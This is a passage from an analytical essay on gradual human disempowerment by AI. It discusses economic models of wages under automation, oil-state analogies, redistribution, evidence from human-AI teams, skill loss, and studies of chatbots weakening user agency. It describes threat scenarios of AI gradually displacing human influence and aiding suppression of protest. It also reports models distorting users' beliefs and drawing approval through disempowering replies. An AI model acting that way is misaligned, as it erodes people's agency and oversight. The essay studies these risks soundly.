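These links are plausible, but nobody has measured how strong they would be. The tobacco example also shows that public resistance can win, since many governments now tax cigarettes heavily and ban their advertising. This took decades, but the companies' power over the public did not become permanent in that time.

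### The comparison with oil states

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already get most of their revenue from something other than their citizens' work. Most of them sell oil. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, while the government can use its revenue to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government funded by AI profits might become similarly independent of its citizens.

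Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, take the comparison too far when they claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries whose governments spend heavily on public jobs and services for citizens but give them little say in how the country is run. Their situation resembles relative disempowerment much more than absolute disempowerment.

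Norway was already a democracy when it began to produce oil, and it has remained one. Oil money may therefore do more to keep an unaccountable government in power than to corrupt an accountable one. Researchers also disagree about whether oil generally makes countries less democratic. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that it generally did not.

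In other respects, AI could weaken citizens more than oil does. Oil states still need human soldiers, police and officials, whom AI might replace. Oil also lies within the state that taxes it, whereas an AI company can shift its profits abroad. A country without large AI companies could lose the taxes its workers used to pay and gain little in return.

### Comparative advantage and the price of an hour

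Some economists reply that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the more capable party's time is limited. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by operating and leaving the typing to him. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a version of this argument in which humans are to an AGI as ants are to humans. The AGI might still benefit from trading with people, since it would have to give up one task to do another.

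But the principle does not determine how much the weaker party will earn. Suppose an hour of computing costs 2 dollars and does what takes a person 100 hours. An employer with access to the computer would then pay a person at most 2 cents an hour for that task. People might earn more at work that computers do less efficiently. If replacing an hour of nursing took five hours of computing, a nurse could charge up to 10 dollars an hour. The surgeon needs a secretary because she can't add hours to her own day, but an AI company can add computing hours by buying more chips.

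Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies this reasoning to a whole economy. He assumes that computers can do all valuable work if they have enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while hospitality, the arts and academic economics may be supplementary.

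Under these assumptions, computers eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work. Any of it left entirely to people would stay the same size while AI's part kept growing, and would hold the economy back. Some supplementary work may remain human for good, but only because people do it so cheaply that automating it would waste computing power. Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that AI won't take over most human work because the work isn't important enough, but Restrepo raises it only as a possibility. Even if it happens, people would keep their jobs but have little bargaining power, because a strike by workers the economy does not need would put little pressure on anyone.

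Labour's share of income would fall towards zero in Restrepo's model, though perhaps not soon. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and all the world's computers at about 10^21. On those figures, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing power of the world's computers, which would take about 16 to 23 years to match the brains if their capacity doubled every year. The comparison is crude, because a program may need far more or far less computing than a brain to do the same job. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, describe Restrepo's results as predictions about a world with abundant computing as well as AGI, and that abundance could arrive much later than AGI.

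Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce as much as they did before, so in a competitive economy their combined pay could not fall below what they would produce there. In the example, if a person's hour were worth only 2 cents in every task, goods that once took an hour of labour would also cost about 2 cents.

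The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and AI businesses could outbid them for both. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could lose access to necessities in this way. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That total includes landowners' income, so its rise would not necessarily help a tenant who owns no land.

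### How wages could fall and recover

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the path to full automation. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines take on harder tasks as computing improves. Automation makes the economy more productive, but it also pushes workers into the tasks that remain, which eventually lowers wages. Investment in machines raises wages as long as production still needs people for those tasks. The result depends on whether automation or investment goes faster:

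| Scenario | Assumption | Effect on wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | Wages keep rising, with output growing about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
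| Bout of automation | Machines soon take over many tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

After a collapse in this model, an hour of work earns only what a person could produce without machines. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, that is about 36 per cent of the initial wage. Their result is compatible with Restrepo's proof because Restrepo compares wages under AGI with those in an economy that has no computing power, while Korinek and Suh start from one in which machines already make workers more productive. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes that wages may decline in this race even if full automation never arrives.

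The scenarios are illustrations, and different assumptions change the results. If production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as a mineral that accounts for a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. If AI also automates research, faster technical progress could make wages rise again after a collapse.

Scarce computing power would at first slow the automation of work. When an AI becomes able to do a task but there are too few chips to run it, people continue to do some of the work. Their wages fall as companies add chips, until machines do the whole task. If other tasks still need people, further investment then raises wages again. Korinek and Suh expect high profits to attract enough investment to end the chip shortage.

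A society could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers. In their 20-year scenario, a government could keep wages growing indefinitely by holding back automation after year 14. The economy would give up little output at first, but eventually almost all the output it could have had. Pressure to open the reserved jobs to AI would also grow if, for instance, AI judges proved fairer than human ones.

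That cost comes from a policy designed to make wages grow as fast as possible. Reserving for humans only the jobs that carry authority, such as judge, legislator and army officer, might cost far less. It would do little for most people's pay but could protect human influence more directly, as long as the people in those jobs did more than sign what AI had drafted.

### Whether people would resist

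Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out how people would react. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of influence leads to another, but few ways a loss provokes people to reverse it. Jedlička thinks such reactions make a smooth decline unlikely. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, English farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI.

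People might also act before the harm arrives. Jedlička argues that the expectation of a technological singularity could cause a "social singularity", a political upheaval that changes or stops AI development. Similarly, customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries. For example, the European Union's stronger social protection might soften the effects of job losses, while elsewhere people who depend on AI for income or companionship might clash with those who have lost their jobs to it.

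Kulveit and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They argue that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence policy and opinion, that countries that held back would fall behind those that did not, and that AI could help governments prevent effective protest. Jedlička regards the last point as an assumption that lets them avoid describing a conflict. He is right that they say little about conflict in their scenarios, but they believe people can still intervene, and they propose ways to do so.

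Jedlička's historical examples only partly support his argument. The Luddites failed to stop the machines. The Hollywood writers won limits on AI because the studios still needed them, and a strike has little effect once an employer can manage without the strikers. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when the harm is still small and people have less reason to organise. Jedlička accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a government that suppressed a revolt might end up stronger.

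### Votes, capital, law and redistribution

A government that no longer needed its people's work would still need their votes, as long as it held honest elections and obeyed the results. At present, a government that ignored an election would need thousands of officials, judges and soldiers to cooperate, and some would refuse. Automating their jobs could remove that obstacle. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that more direct democracy would be enough to protect people's influence, since it would make the state more vulnerable to the people or AI systems that shaped public opinion.

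Ownership of capital could replace wages as a source of income. In Korinek and Suh's model, a single representative household owns all the machines, so its total income can rise while its wages collapse. Real ownership is much more unequal, and people without savings would gain nothing unless others shared with them.

Even owners of capital could lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which held a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose the economy grows by 18 per cent a year, as it eventually does in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, while a family's fortune grows by 13 per cent because the family spends part of its returns. After 16 years, the family is seven times richer, but its share of all wealth has halved.

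Redistribution could help people who own nothing, but governments would need a new source of revenue. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

s / (1 + εs)

Here s is labour's share of income, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxation. If ε is 0.5, for illustration, the maximum falls from 46 per cent of GDP when s is 60 per cent to under 10 per cent when s is 10 per cent.

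Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. An AI company might owe, for example, 10 cents on every dollar of final use. Each country would tax the AI used within its borders, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue. Companies could misreport their tokens, so the proposal relies on cloud providers to audit them. Governments of countries with leading AI companies might try to block the tax.

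A new tax could protect people's income without protecting their influence. A payment that the government can cut at will leaves people more dependent than shares they own or a right that courts enforce. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the returns. Such schemes can last. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, though its politicians have reduced the payment when the state was short of money.

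Laws could require human oversight of important decisions or restrict what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps. A company has more to gain from evading a rule when the rule cuts further into its profits, and a country that is alone in enforcing it may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

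### Employment and labour's share so far

Kulveit and colleagues cite a labour share for the United States that has stayed near 60 per cent for more than a century. Other measures, which cover only businesses, show a decline that began around 2000, long before AI could do much office work. A further fall would therefore not by itself show that AI was responsible.

The clearest sign of change is in young people's employment. In a 2025 study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment among experienced workers held steady. The study measured how many people had jobs, not how many were looking for one, so it does not show that unemployment had risen by 16 per cent, as Irwin and colleagues claim when citing it. Employers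 may also have hired fewer beginners for reasons other than AI, such as high interest rates. If the gap lasts, there will eventually be fewer experienced people able to check AI's work.

Wages alone could not show whether a loss was permanent. Irwin and colleagues note that British real wages stagnated between about 1790 and 1830 while output per worker rose quickly, a period economic historians call Engels' pause. Wages later recovered, but the economy still needed workers then. A similar slump today could be another pause or the start of a lasting decline, and the early figures would look much the same. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to measure influence more directly, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how much elections still change what governments do.

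## Working in partnership with AI

Many people who accept that AI will surpass them at some tasks expect to stay relevant by working with it. They think a person with an AI will do better than either alone, so employers and patients will always have a reason to keep a human involved. This hope is more about being useful than about having authority, but the two are connected because someone who understands the work is more likely to notice when an AI gets it wrong. The hope could fail if the person has nothing to add, or loses the ability to add anything after years of relying on AI.

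### Licklider's symbiosis

The idea of a partnership with computers is older than the personal computer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) modelled this partnership on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larvae live and feed inside the tree. Licklider hoped that people and computers would become as closely linked and that together they would "think as no human brain has ever thought".

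In 1957 J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of his working hours. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He plotted graphs for hours, then understood them as soon as they were finished. He spent several more hours converting six sets of measurements into a comparable form, then compared them in seconds. He admitted that he was the only subject and might not be typical.

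In Licklider's division of the work, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle rare situations that the program did not cover. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data and do the clerical work between decisions. They might also suggest diagnoses or recognise patterns, but only in a secondary role.

Licklider had reserved both forming hypotheses and judging results for people. By 2026, AI had taken over part of this work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested formed their own hypotheses, but they judged the results badly.

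Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He called it "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. Licklider calculated that this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 might be "10 or 500". He also wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

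He also described systems that he did not regard as partnerships. In some large military and information systems, engineers had aimed for full automation and fallen short, and the remaining staff did whatever the machines could not yet do. Such staff are useful only until engineers automate the remaining tasks. Anyone who claims that humans will stay relevant beside AI therefore has to show that they contribute something that further automation will not replace.

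### Whether a tool can become part of the mind

Some philosophers think a person and a tool can be more closely joined than Licklider's partners. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened inside the head. Tetris players, for example, rotate falling shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they fit. Rotating a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000.

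Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as a person with a normal memory would. They give four reasons for treating the notebook as part of his mind: he nearly always consults it when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he accepts that information automatically, and he consciously accepted it when he wrote it down. They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary.

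The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in 2001 that a tool can be closely connected to someone's thinking without being part of it. The dispute continues, but it may matter less in practice than in philosophy. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if an AI only supports a user's reasoning without being part of it, whoever disrupts that support owes the user a justification.

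Andy Clark applied the theory to generative AI in 2025. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued that AI systems can in principle become parts of their users' minds, and called for "extended cognitive hygiene", habits that ensure delegated thinking strengthens a person's own thinking. *Doom Researching* distinguishes augmentation, in which people do more with AI than they could before, from substitution, in which AI does what they would otherwise have done and they stop practising it. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) goes further than Clark and proposes that an AI becomes part of its user's mind when the two adapt to each other, the AI does the same job as a mental function, and its output directly affects what the user thinks or does.

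The condition of automatic acceptance is a problem for all these proposals. Otto trusts his notebook without checking it, but people should check what a language model tells them because it can sound confident when it is wrong. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude that someone who uses a language model well is consulting it, not extending their mind with it. They prefer José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's term "AI extenders" for tools that increase people's abilities without requiring automatic trust.

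The theory is also less reassuring about human agency than it might seem. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who has wrongly written in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street, so he believes it is there and walks to 51st Street. Anyone who could write in Otto's notebook could therefore change his beliefs. Otto writes in it himself, but a company trains and updates a language model and can withdraw it, so if the model is part of the user's mind, the company controls part of that mind.

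Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Their suggestion is a reason to give users legal protection against such interference, but does not itself provide that protection. *Instrumental succession*, which argues that people should actively pursue a merger with AI, says the merger has already begun and that a few powerful people and organisations are setting its terms.

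### What each partner has to know

A person and an AI can do better together than either would alone only if each has information the other lacks and someone knows which of them to trust in a given case. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A person reviews the answers and overrides 20 of them. Five overrides correct an error, and 15 replace a right answer with a wrong one. The person has corrected half of the AI's mistakes, but the score has fallen from 90 to 90 + 5 − 15 = 80.

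When a person overrides an AI's answer to a yes-or-no question, the override is right only if the AI was wrong. The person therefore improves accuracy only if more than half of their overrides are right. This is hard with an AI that is right nine times in ten, because random overrides would be right only one time in ten.

When a person and an AI answer the same questions, the person's overall score matters less than how they do on the questions the AI gets wrong. If the AI gets 90 of 100 questions right, the person gets 80, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about two questions, so someone who always knew which answer to trust could score about 98. But if the person also misses all ten questions that the AI gets wrong, no way of choosing between their answers can score more than 90.

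As AI improves, a person can go from helping to doing harm without becoming any less skilled. Imagine a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of an AI's errors and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of its correct answers:

| AI alone, right answers per 1,000 | Errors the reviewer corrects | Right answers the reviewer spoils | Score of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 80 | 45 | 935 |
| 940 | 48 | 47 | 941 |
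| 990 | 8 | 50 | 948 |

This reviewer increases the weakest AI's number of correct answers by 35 but reduces the strongest AI's by 42, because the stronger AI leaves few errors to fix and many correct answers to reject by mistake. The reviewer could do better by objecting only when very confident, if that confidence reliably indicated when the AI was wrong.

The rule about half of the overrides assumes that all mistakes are equally serious. If the five corrected errors were missed cancers and the 15 spoiled answers led to unnecessary biopsies, a hospital might still want the reviewer. When a question has more than two possible answers, some overrides replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves the number of errors unchanged.

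### Experiments on people working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large improvement. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

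The outcome depended strongly on which partner was better to begin with. When people were better, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people reduced its performance by 0.54. One of the experiments shows both effects, with the same kind of display and equally accurate AI in two tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
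|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The people judging hotel reviews did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. Showing people explanations of the AI's answers, or how confident it was in them, made no significant difference on average.

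These results come from older systems, many of them simple classifiers, and they varied widely between experiments. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI made a suggestion and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues also excluded tasks that either people or AI cannot do alone, where a partnership might be most valuable. Teams lost accuracy mainly when choosing between fixed options. In open-ended work such as writing, they did slightly better on average than the better partner alone, though the gain may have been due to chance.

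Some later experiments with chatbots point the same way. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Doctors using it scored a median of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for doctors without it.

Other studies show people trusting AI too much. In one that Margondai and colleagues cite, radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from its usual level of about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. In another, recruiters who received better AI advice read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. When AI is usually right, people have little reason to keep checking it, so they can miss the errors they are most needed to catch.

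Partnership has clearer benefits for beginners. Margondai and colleagues report that AI raised the output of new customer-support agents by roughly 30 per cent or more. In a 2023 experiment, management consultants completed 12 per cent more tasks with AI and worked 25 per cent faster. But they could not easily tell where the AI's ability ended, and on a task just beyond it, they were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly with AI than without it.

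### Chess teams and the frontier systems of 2026

Chess was long the favourite example of people who believe in partnership with AI. Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, but in the "freestyle" tournaments of the following decade, human-computer teams beat strong machines playing alone. Players in these tournaments could use any computers they liked. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* notes that the winners were the teams that had worked out the best way of using both players and computers, rather than the best players or the owners of the best computers. In 2005, two American amateurs won such a tournament with ordinary computers.

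The advantage did not last. Chess programs improved until a player who changed a program's move was more likely to make it worse than better, as in the last row of the reviewer table. Freestyle tournaments became rare, so it is uncertain when human partners stopped helping. Today a strong program alone plays about as well as any team. People can still contribute by choosing openings or deciding where the program should search more deeply, but this now seldom wins a game.

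Chess has fixed rules and a goal that nobody disputes, which makes it easier to automate than most work. The history of human-computer chess teams shows that a valuable partnership can be temporary, but not how long one would last in medicine or scientific research, where people disagree about what counts as success.

The evidence on the frontier systems of 2026 is mostly indirect. OpenAI's staff often stepped in during the longer tasks its agents completed, which suggests that human help still mattered, though some of it may have been unnecessary. An experienced researcher might have advised the agents in the test by Kirgis and colleagues to persist with their first ideas, but only an experiment could show whether that would have saved the papers. Alpöge says that the general approach in the work on the Riemann Hypothesis was his.

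All three cases suggest that people still contributed most by choosing a direction and recognising when the work was going wrong. To test this properly, researchers would need to give the same long tasks to an AI alone, an expert alone and the two together, then repeat the comparison with each new model. If the expert contributed less each time, the partnership would be changing as it did in chess.

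### Russell's enfeeblement argument

Partnership might also fail because people become less capable. Stuart Russell calls this danger enfeeblement in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Civilisation survives only because each generation learns from the one before, and Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years on teaching and learning. Most of it is hard work, which people do partly because nobody else will run the world for them. If machines could run it, people would have less reason to learn how. Within a few generations, nobody might be able to take back control or even judge how well the machines were running things.

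People can become dependent even on an AI that serves them perfectly. It may be sensible for any one person not to spend ten years learning a job that a machine already does, but if everyone makes that choice, humanity becomes permanently dependent. E. M. Forster imagined the result in his 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which people live underground in a machine that supplies all their needs and nobody can repair it when it breaks down.

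Russell worries mainly that people will not bother to learn. One objection is that people also learn for pleasure and status. Millions study chess, although no human can beat the best programs. Enjoyment may preserve chess and music, but it seems less likely to produce enough people who can inspect a power grid or audit a bank's software. Another objection is that AI can teach people as well as replace them, so those who want to learn could become more capable than ever. This is a better answer to the claim that people will be unable to learn than to Russell's worry about motivation.

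Earlier warnings of this kind have often been wrong. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about a king who fears that writing will weaken memory, yet few people now think writing has made humanity less intelligent. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite a review of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used more technology were less likely to suffer cognitive impairment. People with healthy minds may use more technology, so the last finding does not show that technology protected them. The calculator findings may not apply to chatbots, which can supply a whole argument, because calculator users still have to decide what to calculate.

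### Evidence that skills decline

The most discussed evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors before and after their clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths. According to Margondai and colleagues, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of procedures before the AI was introduced. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they did without it, a fall of about a fifth.

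This was an observational study of 19 doctors, so other changes could explain the fall. Critics pointed out that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. The study also did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which affects detection too. Neither the average number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths declined significantly, though both would be expected to decline if the doctors had become less skilled. The result is a reason to run a better study, but hospitals should not treat it as an established harm of using AI.

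Aviation has a longer record. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which pilots used to automated cockpits kept most of their manual flying skill but got worse at keeping track of the aircraft's situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. These are the skills that a person supervising AI needs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with the hardest cases and takes away the everyday practice that would prepare them.

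Randomised experiments give better evidence about cause, though they usually measure effects over hours or weeks. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* describes an experiment in which students using ChatGPT wrote essays as good as those of students helped by a human expert, but did much less to plan and monitor their own work, which the researchers called "metacognitive laziness". The paper also reviews studies that report small to medium improvements in higher-order thinking when AI gave students feedback or alternatives to compare.

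In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported an experiment with 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant did not finish the task significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things scored higher than those who mainly had it write the code. The quiz came soon after the task, so the experiment did not measure whether the difference lasted.

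Unlike the colonoscopy study, which concerns skills that experts may have lost, this experiment concerns skills that people had not yet learned. Failure to learn could be the more serious problem, because today's experts can regain a neglected skill with practice, while someone who never learned it would have to start from the beginning.

### Agency in conversations with AI

People can lose agency without losing any skill, for example by letting an AI decide what they should want. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using software that summarised them without showing researchers the raw text. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values.

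For example, someone might want to oppose a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic growth first, or draft a public comment that does not express what they think. In the third case, the person still understands the situation and knows what matters to them, but their action does not reflect their views.

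Severe cases were rare. The most common were conversations that could seriously distort a person's view of reality, which made up fewer than one in a thousand. In about one in 300 conversations, the user showed signs of being severely vulnerable. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked Claude dozens of times to write romantic messages and tell them when to send them, and apparently used the text with few changes. Others called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. A few users later regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me".

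Even at a rate of one in a thousand, 100 million conversations would include 100,000 severe cases. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common in the conversations that users submitted as feedback, though this may reflect a change in who sent feedback. Users rated conversations with such cases more favourably than average. Training an AI to win immediate approval may therefore encourage the behaviour that weakens people's agency.

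The study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did next or what they truly value. It covered one company's product, and an automated system rated the transcripts. Sharma and colleagues do not count every loss of skill as disempowerment. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still go where she wants. The loss matters when she needs the skill to see her situation accurately or act on her own values. By that standard, forgetting how to check an AI's advice is much worse than forgetting long division.

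Sharma and colleagues add a step to accounts of gradual disempowerment. People will probably compete with others who use AI before they compete with AI that works alone. If the people using AI produce more but follow its judgments instead of their own values, they could win jobs and influence from people who think for themselves. The economy would then reflect human values less and less, even while humans still appeared to be doing the work.

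Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested AI assistants directly. They used language models to write 3,000 messages from imaginary users and to grade the replies of 25 models. The test covers six behaviours:

- asking for missing information
- respecting the user's values
- correcting false claims
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- keeping social boundaries

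In one test, a student asks a model to help them understand a statistical problem without giving the answer. An older Claude model explained the answer anyway and scored 0 out of 10. A later one asked a guiding question, suggested an experiment and scored 10.

Support for agency was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at respecting users' values, which the test measured by giving users unusual preferences, such as caring more about palindromes than money. More capable models were not consistently better at supporting agency. Sturgeon and colleagues compared some of the AI grades with ratings from 468 people, but they did not measure whether the replies affected users' lives. Some of the standards are debatable. A tired person who asks an AI to make a decision may be exercising agency by choosing to delegate, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring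 to someone else need not be disempowering.

### Designs that preserve judgement

Designers can build AI that requires more effort from its users, but it is often slower or less comfortable to use. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Students using an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48 per cent better in practice sessions than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse when they later sat an exam without it. Another group used a version with hints from teachers and instructions not to give away answers, and did 127 per cent better in practice. This design removed most of the harm to learning, but the group did only about as well in the exam as the students who had practised without AI.

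Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, such designs reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that competes for users therefore has little reason to choose those designs, just as it has little reason to discourage conversations that users rate highly.

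Margondai and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, like the manual flying that pilots do in training. Suppose a doctor using AI gets 95 of every 100 cases right. Working alone, she gets 85 right if she practises regularly and 65 if she does not. If she practises by handling a tenth of her cases without AI, her average while the AI is available falls from 95 to 94. Practice then improves her overall results only if the AI is unavailable for more than about 5 per cent of cases. It may also help her catch the AI's mistakes, but a hospital that looked only at this year's results would be tempted to end regular practice. Practice matters more to a society that wants to be able to replace the AI than to a hospital that expects to keep using it.

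Organisations can also test how well people check an AI's work. If a hospital secretly inserts 50 known errors into the AI's reports and the reviewers find only 10, their approval is weak evidence that a report is correct. Ben Green, who surveyed 41 government policies requiring human oversight of algorithms, concluded in 2022 that people mostly could not provide the oversight required and that the policies created a false sense of security. Margondai and colleagues therefore want regulators to set standards for how many errors people catch, instead of only requiring a person to be present.

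AI itself could help people decide whom to trust. In experiments cited by Margondai and colleagues, weaker judges who listened to two AI systems argue opposite sides chose the right answer up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the debate. The debaters had information that the judges lacked. In other settings the benefit shrank or disappeared, so debate may not work for all the decisions where people most need help.

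Where an AI is consistently better at finding the right answer, the most accurate design may leave people out of individual decisions. People could still decide what the AI should aim for, and accuracy is the wrong standard for that choice. For example, an AI may correctly predict that an operation would give a patient two more years of life, and she may still refuse because she would rather spend her remaining time at home. Her refusal would count as an error in an experiment that measured survival, but it is a mistake for her only if she has misunderstood the choice or did not really want what she chose.

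## Enhancing human brains to keep pace

Partnership with AI leaves the human brain as it is. In chess, programs eventually improved so much that their human partners had little to add. Some people therefore want to improve the brain itself, either by changing genes that affect its development or by connecting it to a computer.

### Hawking's warning and the press

In September 2001, the German magazine *Focus* asked the physicist Stephen Hawking which was more likely to succeed humankind, robots with superior artificial intelligence or a genetically engineered super-race. AP's *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001) reported that humans would have to improve themselves through genetic engineering to compete with AI. A day later, in *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking*, Paton Walsh (2001) wrote in the *Observer* that Hawking wanted people to modify their DNA to keep ahead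 of computers.

KurzweilAI.net also ran the story, then asked Hawking for his original words, which Angelica (2001) published in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*. Hawking had said that genetic engineering could improve the human race, but slowly, because people would have to wait about 18 years to see the effect of a change, while computers were doubling their speed and memory every 18 months. He saw a real danger that computers would develop intelligence and take over. He thought people urgently needed to develop direct connections to the brain so that computers could add to human intelligence instead of opposing it.

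Angelica blamed the confusion on translation into German and back. Both newspaper reports mentioned connecting brains to computers, but only after the genetics. They also quoted Hawking as recommending the genetic route "if we want biological systems to remain superior to electronic ones". That sentence is not in the wording Hawking supplied, and its origin is unclear. Without it, Hawking was proposing that people join with computers rather than stay ahead of them.

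His two figures show why genetics looked hopeless as a way to keep ahead of machines. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, it doubles 12 times in 18 years and ends up 4,096 times as fast. That would not make machines 4,096 times as intelligent, because computing speed is not intelligence, as Thorstad's figures on transistors show. The delay is still a problem because parents and doctors must choose a child's genes before birth, while engineers can redesign an AI several times before the child starts school.

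### Kurzweil's reply

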